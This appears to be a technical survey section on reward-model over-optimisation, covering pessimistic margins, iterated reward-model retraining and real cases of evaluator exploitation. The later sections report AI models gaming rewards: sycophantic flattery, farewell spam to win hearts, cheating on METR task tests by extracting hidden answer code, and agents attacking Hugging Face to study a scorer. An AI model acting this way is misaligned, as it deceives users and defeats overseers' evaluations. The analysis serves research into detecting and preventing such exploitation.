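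A margin can correlate perfectly with the learned reward's error and still be too small to make the pessimistic score a lower bound. Suppose the learned reward exceeds the gold reward by 1, 2 and 3 at three points in training, and the margins subtracted from it are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The pessimistic score is then too high by 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1. Such a margin could still improve the policy considerably, because it lowers the scores of the most overrated responses the most, so good performance doesn't establish that the pessimistic score is a lower bound.

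A direct test would be easy to run in simulation. A researcher could use the starting policy's responses to put the pessimistic score and the gold reward on the same scale, fix the margins, and then count how often the pessimistic score stays below the gold reward at each stage of training. With 400 independent responses per stage, the estimate of a true 95% rate would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The rate on the starting policy's responses would show whether the margins were right before optimisation, and the later rates would show whether they stayed right during it.

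## Experiments with reward models updated during training

Developers can retrain the reward model while the policy trains, so that it learns from recent responses. This reduces its errors on the policy's responses, but its score can still exceed the true reward. Improving the inference network in a variational autoencoder, by contrast, tightens the ELBO, which is a lower bound even before the improvement.

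### How updating reduces the overstatement

In the earlier example, the true reward of an answer of x hundred words was 4x − x², and the reward model could only fit a straight line. Suppose the policy moves from 100 to 200 words, which raises the true reward from 3 to 4. A line fitted at 100 words has a slope of 2, so the learned reward rises by 2, which is 1 more than the true reward. If the developers refit the line at 150 words, where the slope is 1, the learned reward rises by 1 over the first 50 words and by 0.5 over the next 50. The total rise of 1.5 is 0.5 too high. With ten equal steps and a refit before each, the total rise is 0.1 too high.

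This holds fairly generally. Suppose that on the current policy's responses the reward model's errors are uncorrelated with its scores, as they are for a least-squares fit with unlimited data. A small policy update multiplies each response's probability by exp(t r̂) and rescales, where t is the size of the step. The average error then changes at an initial rate of

Cov_π(ε, r̂) = 0,

so the overstatement from one step grows only with t². Covering the same distance in N steps, with a refit before each, leaves about 1/N of it. With limited data the result is worse, because the optimiser's curse makes the covariance positive.

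Refitting the reward model brings its average error on the current policy's responses close to zero, so unless every score is exactly right, some are still too high.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a simulation to measure how much retraining the reward model helps. In each of four rounds, they sampled pairs of responses from the latest policy, labelled them with a gold reward model, trained a new reward model on the labels and optimised a policy against it. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the learned reward models 70 million or 160 million. Each round supplied comparisons for 1,000 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating human feedback. Every policy trained for 6,000 PPO steps with a very small KL coefficient (0.0001). They ran each configuration with eight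 random seeds, except for one that had four.

In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances if each round restarted from the original policy. The gap between the average learned reward and the average gold reward also narrowed from round to round. Gains were small after three rounds for most methods, and some over-optimisation remained in every configuration.

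Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data, since by the fourth round the pooled dataset was four times as large as the first. But using only the latest comparisons, or a sample from all rounds no larger than the original dataset, also prevented the collapse. So it must also have helped that some of the comparisons came from policies that had already trained against a reward model.

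They also combined the reward models themselves. With the smaller models, averaging the scores from every round did no better than using the newest model alone. With the larger models, taking the minimum score across rounds, which is a pessimistic rule, did nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round. The plain average did too, so little of this result can be credited to pessimism.

Better reward models often failed to repair a policy that earlier ones had damaged. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. With the same data strategy, results improved in every round when the policy restarted from its original state. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to the policy's responses becoming less varied after long optimisation.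 Starting each round from a mixture of the previous policy's weights and the weights that policy had started from gave steady improvement on average, but the worst seeds did not recover. Restarting from the original state is more reliable, but it discards anything useful the policy had learned.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the learned and gold rewards by rescaling each to mean 0 and variance 1 and measuring the distance between the two distributions of scores. In every round, this distance grew again at high KL. But it can't show whether the learned reward is too high or too low, because rescaling removes any constant overstatement. It also ignores which response got which score, so it is zero even if two equally common responses have gold rewards of 1 and −1 but learned rewards of −1 and 1.

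More rounds of retraining would not necessarily make the reward model stable. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if retraining it on responses from the policy it produces would give the same reward model. Existing theory guarantees convergence to a stable model if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses. PPO generally violates that condition.

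In the straight-line example, suppose every round restarts at 100 words and the KL penalty lets the policy move 50 words for each unit of slope. The table gives the answer length after each round. With pooled comparisons, the slope is the average of the slopes at all earlier lengths, because each comparison is between two answers from the same round.

| Round | Latest comparisons only | All comparisons pooled |
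|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 150 |
| 3 | 200 | 150 |
| 4 | 100 | 150 |

When the reward model is trained on only the latest comparisons, the policy's response length alternates forever, and the swings would grow with a weaker KL penalty. Pooling the comparisons makes the length settle at 150 words, which maximizes true reward minus the penalty, so pooling helps here for a reason unrelated to the amount of data.

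The settled line is also a stable reward model, and it produces the best policy the penalty allows. But if it agrees with the true reward at 150 words, it lies above the true reward at every other length. The learned reward is then an upper bound on the true reward, not a lower bound like the ELBO.

### Labels from checks and outcomes

Wolf and colleagues could label as many responses as they liked with their gold model, whereas real developers would have to pay people to label them. In mathematics, a program that checks final answers can supply the labels instead. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used such a program to update a reward model at every step of policy training.

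For each question, the policy writes 16 answers. The reward model, which is given the correct answer, scores them, and these scores determine the policy update. To update the reward model, the training program randomly picks one of the answers that Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, accepts as correct. An assistant language model rewrites this answer to end in a wrong result, trying again until the checker rejects the rewrite. The reward model is then trained to score the original above the rewrite. Questions without a valid pair are left out of the reward model's update.

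The method relies on the checker being right when it accepts an answer. In a test by Hong and colleagues, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct. Its rejections were much less reliable, and it rejected 204 of the 549 correct answers because it fails to read answers in unexpected formats. So if the assistant accidentally leaves an answer correct, the checker may still reject it and let a false label through.

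With a static reward model, accuracy on MATH500 began to fall at about step 120, dropping from 58% to below 52%, while the average training reward approached 1. With joint updates, the training reward stayed around 0.5. The table gives the MATH500 accuracies that Hong and colleagues report for two small models.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.63% | 29.58% |
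| Math-Verify alone | 57.55% | 34.20% |
| Static reward model | 29.70% | 20.70% |
| Reward model with joint updates | 58.05% | 34.88% |

The 29.70% for the static reward model is far below the 52% given in the account of the training run. The lower figure may come from later in training, but by either figure the policy ended up worse than it was before training.

Updating the reward model clearly prevented a failure here, but it beat using the checker directly as the reward by only 0.5 points for one model and 0.7 for the other, so most of the benefit was available without any reward model. Hong and colleagues' method would be more valuable in a field where a checker accepts too few responses to serve as the reward, though the accepted responses would still have to be correct.

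The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set was 89.4% before training and stayed at about 89.7% throughout the joint updates. Despite this similar accuracy, the policy exploited the static model badly and the updated one hardly at all, so a developer who monitored only test accuracy would have had no warning of the exploitation. A training reward of about 0.5 also doesn't mean that the updated scores are accurate on average. The updates use only the difference between two scores, so a constant error in the scores could arise without affecting them.

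Robotics offers another source of labels, since each attempt at a physical task ends in success or failure. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, train a reward model to predict, at each moment of an attempt, the probability that the robot will eventually succeed. On average, this probability does not change from one moment to the next, because it already accounts for everything the robot has observed. They therefore train each prediction to match the next one, and the last prediction to match the outcome, so that a single label helps train the predictions for the whole attempt.

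In these experiments, the reward model was retrained on the policy's latest attempts as the policy improved. In real-world tests, this raised success rates by 20–26% over the initial policy. Under unfamiliar conditions, the gain was 35–36% over the initial policy and 15–20% over training with a fixed reward model.

The probability of success depends on the policy, so the correct prediction changes during training, just as the posterior does in an autoencoder. If the old policy succeeded 40% of the time from a certain position and the new one succeeds 80% of the time, the old prediction is 0.4 too low. The old prediction is too high for positions that the new policy handles worse. Retraining corrects both errors, and comparing the new predictions with the robot's own attempts shows whether it has worked.

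### Reweighting old comparisons

Where new labels are too expensive, developers can try to get more from the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, but gives each pair the weight

w = π(y_w|x) π(y_l|x) / [π₁(y_w|x) π₁(y_l|x)],

where π is the current policy and π₁ is the policy that produced the data. Pairs that the current policy would often produce count for more. Multiplying by w replaces each pair's old probability with its current one, so the average weighted loss on the old data equals the ordinary loss on the current policy's pairs. With unlimited data, the reward model's loss then approaches the lowest that its model class can achieve for the current policy.

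With limited data, a few pairs may receive nearly all the weight. A weighted average over n comparisons is about as precise as a plain average over n/E[w²] of them. In the earlier example, where the policy moved by shifting a normal distribution, E[w²] for a pair is exp(4 × KL). At 1 nat from the starting policy, 100,000 weighted comparisons are therefore about as precise as 1,800 unweighted ones. The equivalent number falls to 34 at 2 nats and to less than one at 4 nats. The paper's error bound is proportional to the largest weight, so if that weight grows tenfold, keeping the same bound requires roughly a hundred times as much data.

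To keep the variance manageable, the experiments with language models adjust the weights to limit large ratios, then raise them to the power 0.001. This leaves so little of the correction that a pair the current policy is a million times more likely to produce gets a weight of at most 1.014. The variance falls, but the bias that the weights were supposed to remove comes back.

The method nevertheless improved results. A 1-billion-parameter policy wrote summaries of Reddit posts that an 8-billion-parameter gold model scored above the reference summary 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after two rounds of reweighting, averaged over three seeds. But the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed test, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and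 71.7% with two. Much of the improvement probably came from letting the policy move further from the original.

Reweighting also adds no evidence about responses missing from the data. If the policy finds a phrase that the reward model overrates, and the phrase appears in none of the comparisons, no choice of weights can correct its score.

### Rewards revised by the system's own judgements

Open-ended tasks such as fiction have no checker, and human labels are slow to collect. Several systems from 2026 instead use language models to revise the reward. The reward usually comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model applies to each response.

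*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains policies for writing and role play and lets a language model redesign the reward every five training steps. The language model examines the policy's recent responses and their scores, looks for a flaw in the reward and proposes several repairs. It can change the criteria, how they are scored or how the scores are combined. For instance, a new criterion against invented statistics may barely lower the overall score of a response that contains them, whereas a direct penalty would lower it more. The system tests the current and proposed rewards on the same recent responses and keeps the current one unless a proposed one is better.

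The results below are for a 4-billion-parameter policy. Quality is the average verdict of three language models, and the exploitation rate is how often responses show patterns typical of reward hacking. Li and colleagues defined those patterns in advance and hid them from the designer.

| | Writing quality | Exploitation | Role-play quality | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
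| Fixed rubric | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

The fixed rubric made exploitation more common in both tasks, while the revised reward made it slightly less common than before training. The designer could not see the audit, so this is better evidence than the reward itself. The audit and the quality scores could still miss errors that all the language models involved share.

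Li and colleagues also started a new run with the final EvoRS reward and kept it fixed throughout. Role-play quality was 60.6, slightly below that of the untrained policy. The final reward was therefore not a reliable measure of quality in general. It worked as the latest in a series of corrections to one particular policy, whereas a lower bound would hold for any policy trained against it.

In Chen, Jiang and colleagues' (2026) *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, a single 8-billion-parameter model writes both the responses and the rubrics, and a smaller frozen model applies the rubrics. The main aim is to keep the scores informative, because the policy learns nothing from a prompt's responses if they all receive the same score. This happened for 44% of prompts by step 1,000 in a system that alternated between training the policy and the rubrics on a fixed schedule, compared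 with about 24.5% under Chen and colleagues' method.

When responses to a prompt differ but receive nearly the same score, the system stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones and later trains the model to write rubrics that separate them. Let m_old be the higher response's score minus the lower one's under the old rubric, and let m be the same response's score minus the other's under a new rubric. The new rubric's reward is m / max(m_old, 0.05), clipped to [−1, 1].

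The order of each pair thus comes from the rubric being replaced. Suppose the old rubric scored the worse response 0.1 higher than the better one. A new rubric that correctly scores it 0.3 lower receives −1, while one that repeats the mistake receives 1. Such mistakes are especially likely because the system selects pairs that the old rubric scored almost equally. If all the scores are equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides the order, and the model then learns to reproduce that arbitrary order.

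Even so, the trained policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the best method with a fixed schedule. The new rubrics also identified the preferred response more often in existing test sets, scoring 49.2 rather than 46.0 on RewardBench2. These outside tests suggest that the stored order was right often enough to be useful, but the system cannot detect where it was wrong. With more training, a shared error could produce larger score differences that would look like progress.

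### A worst-case reward recomputed every round

To obtain an error of known sign, developers would have to combine updating with a margin. In each round t, they could form the set of all reward functions that fit the comparisons collected so far, then choose the policy π_t whose lowest value over that set is highest, with all values measured relative to the reference policy. If the set contains the true reward in every round, the earlier argument for a single dataset applies to each round. The lowest value of π_t is then a lower bound on its true value, and the regret of π_t relative to any other policy π is at most the gap between the highest and lowest values of π over the set. Over T rounds, the total regret is at most the sum of these gaps.

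New labels help this guarantee hold under an adaptive search. The search can use earlier scores to predict a fixed reward model's errors, but it may not be able to predict an annotator's random mistakes on new comparisons. The developers must still make the set wide enough to contain the true reward in all T rounds at once, for example by allowing a failure probability of at most δ/T in each round.

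The regret bound is useful only if the widths shrink, and pessimism can prevent that. Suppose response A is known to be worth 1, while B is truly worth 2 but the data allow any value from 0 to 3. The worst-case rule selects A in every round. If people label only what the policy produces, nobody ever labels B, its width stays at 3, and the policy loses 1 in every round. If the developers also collect one noisy rating of B per round, and the margin after n ratings is 3/√n, the lower limit for B typically passes 1 after about nine ratings, and the policy switches to B. A pessimistic system therefore needs labels for promising responses that its own policy avoids, but most of the systems above collect data only on what the policy produces.

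The guarantee also fails if the set cannot contain the true reward, as in the straight-line example, no matter how often the developers recompute the set. If a language model supplies the comparisons, the set narrows toward that model's preferences, including its errors.

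## Evaluator exploitation observed in frontier systems

In controlled experiments, researchers can compare a learned reward with a gold reward model or an exact check. Developers of commercial systems have no such measure for most of what their users ask, so they often learn that a policy has exploited its evaluator only when somebody notices odd behaviour. The evaluator was a learned reward in some of the cases they have described, and a fixed rule or a test of task completion in others.

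### Rewards based on user reactions

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI doesn't explain in the post how it turned the ratings into scores. But no user has rated the new responses that a model writes during training, so the scores presumably came from a learned reward, a model that predicts ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI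 believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in weights can have a large effect on the optimal policy. Suppose a candid reply and a flattering one are equally likely under the reference policy. The primary signal scores the candid reply 0.6 higher, and the ratings signal scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. Raising the ratings signal's weight from 1 to 1.4 changes the overall result from a 0.1 lead for the candid reply to a 0.1 lead for the flattering one. With β = 0.05, this raises the optimal policy's probability of flattery from 12% to 88%, although neither signal has become less accurate.

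Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations were generally positive, and the small share of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the positive signals from users.

The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so if users give flattery a thumbs-up, it raises both the training reward and the test result. This is a common-mode error, like the errors that members of an ensemble share. The expert testers' judgement was more independent of the ratings, and it was broadly right.

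The ratings signal may have predicted ratings accurately. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. On that view, the error was treating an immediate rating as a measure of what serves users over time, and better predictions of the rating would not have corrected it.

OpenAI published no figures on how much the ratings signal changed the model. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) give such figures for a similar learned reward at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart, which happens for about 0.1% of responses. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, varying only the weight of this reward relative to the rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at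 least a million live prompts.

| Weight of the heart reward | Change in heart reactions | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 0.72% | (baseline) |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight on the heart reward sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even when the user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on this reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

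The farewells explain little of the increase in hearts. Even if adding "bye" to a message doubled its chance of a heart, a 2.1-percentage-point increase in the share of such messages would raise the total by only about 2%, not 28%. Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Whether that counts as exploitation depends on whether users are better off with a more cheerful chatbot, which we can't tell from the number of hearts.

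In a test before this training, the reward model's average scores for ten earlier models had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions among real users. But none of those models had been trained directly on the heart reward, so the test did not measure how the reward model would perform once a policy was optimised against it.

### Errors that spread beyond the reward

OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

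OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI calls it only a reward signal, but *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as a reward model. OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets the reward tended to score the outputs with them higher. If the words add nothing to an answer, this is direct evidence that the reward scored outputs with them too high relative to outputs without them, though it doesn't show whether the scores as a whole were too high.

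The habit also spread to responses that this reward had never scored. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. According to OpenAI, training can carry a rewarded style into other contexts, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning. An LCB on the Nerdy reward might have discouraged the habit where it started, but once the words were in the fine-tuning data, the model could learn them without any reward.

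### Learned and rule-based rewards in the same model

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with both rule-based and learned rewards. For mathematics, code and logic, it used rule-based checks, such as comparing the final answer with a known one or running a program against test cases. For general requests, it used reward models, including one for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of responses labelled by an earlier DeepSeek model.

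*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek trained against the helpfulness model, the reward rose while performance on CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The company calls this reward hacking. The curves alone don't prove it, because the helpfulness model wasn't meant to judge code, and a policy can lose programming skill simply by training on something else. Because of the risk, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning. It used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because a policy can exploit them in large-scale training and retraining them takes substantial computation.

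### Task tests

Rule-based checks and task tests avoid the errors of a learned reward, but a model can exploit their weaknesses. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Each task had tests to evaluate the model's work. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

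The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how one treats those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which three succeed without cheating, four fail and three involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if those attempts are discarded and 60% if cheating counts as success. The tasks lie within its 50% time horizon only in the last case. In METR's data, discarding the cheating attempts also left no results for several of the most informative long tasks.

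The figure of 11.3 hours is a lower bound only if METR detected all the cheating. A model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, which would make the figure too low, but any cheating METR missed counts as success and pushes the estimate up. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also warns that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, they may have learned to evade detection, so a fall in detected cheating would not be clear evidence of improvement.

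A month later, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluator was an automated task scorer, not a learned reward. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR, that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by stealing answers. They caution that their data missed a small part of the activity and that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

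If that reading is right, the agents were looking for information about the evaluator. The limit on overstatement under adaptive search requires that nobody can predict an evaluator's next error from the search history. An agent that learns how an evaluator works may be able to predict its errors without finding them by trial and error.

Both METR reports describe behaviour during evaluations, and neither establishes which training produced it. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations that would try to trace such behaviour to specific reinforcement learning runs.

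Some experimental evidence suggests that training can make models more attentive to their evaluators. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give models different beliefs about what a grader prefers and measure how much their behaviour changes. Models that researchers had trained to exploit coding tasks became more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences, including in tests about broken promises and ethical dilemmas. Højmark and colleagues think their measure might give early warning of exploitation during training, but they have not yet validated it for that purpose.

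### Pessimistic rewards in production

None of the developers' accounts above mentions a pessimistic reward or an estimate of the reward's uncertainty. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update and added sycophancy tests to its release process. In the goblin case, it removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data. Meta adjusted the weights of its rewards, and DeepSeek limited the number of training steps. Rogero doesn't list pessimistic rewards either, but does list other mitigations, such as making tests harder to exploit, monitoring models' written reasoning, and telling a model during training that exploiting the reward is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to disobey instructions. Companies publish little about their reward systems, so developers may use pessimistic rewards without saying so.

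Meta and DeepSeek both used a KL penalty, which gives a lower bound on true reward if the reward errors are sub-Gaussian and average zero under the reference policy. DeepSeek's penalty was much too weak for that bound to be useful. The bound subtracts a constant v/(2β), where v is the variance proxy of the errors and β is the KL coefficient. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, which makes the constant 500v. Its algorithm rescales the rewards for each question to a variance of 1, so as a rough guide, if errors made up even 1% of that variance, the bound would be at least five standard deviations below the learned reward. DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the policy close to its starting point.

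Whether an LCB would have prevented the failures at Meta depends on the response. The training data contained 100,000 responses with hearts, and the link between "bye" and hearts was real, so a margin based on data coverage would probably have been small for an ordinary farewell. Saying goodbye repeatedly to someone typing gibberish is presumably much rarer in the data, and a larger margin might have discouraged it. Han and colleagues instead suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is also high. This adds a second source of evidence about quality, whereas an LCB uses only the uncertainty in the heart reward.

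These cases can't show how often evaluators are wrong, either. Developers investigate behaviour that somebody has noticed, and they rarely report how many similar problems they looked for and did not find. METR notes that how often a model cheats can also depend on the prompts in the evaluation software and the exact wording of the tasks. Rogero finds that studies have reached different conclusions about whether more capable models exploit their evaluators more often.

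Published cases are also a biased sample of reward errors, because policies produce more of the responses that an evaluator overrates and fewer of those it underrates. Users can complain about a chatbot that flatters them, but they are unlikely to notice that it has stopped giving some good kind of answer. When Han and colleagues examined their reward model directly, they found that it sometimes underrated appropriate refusals, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, and they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.
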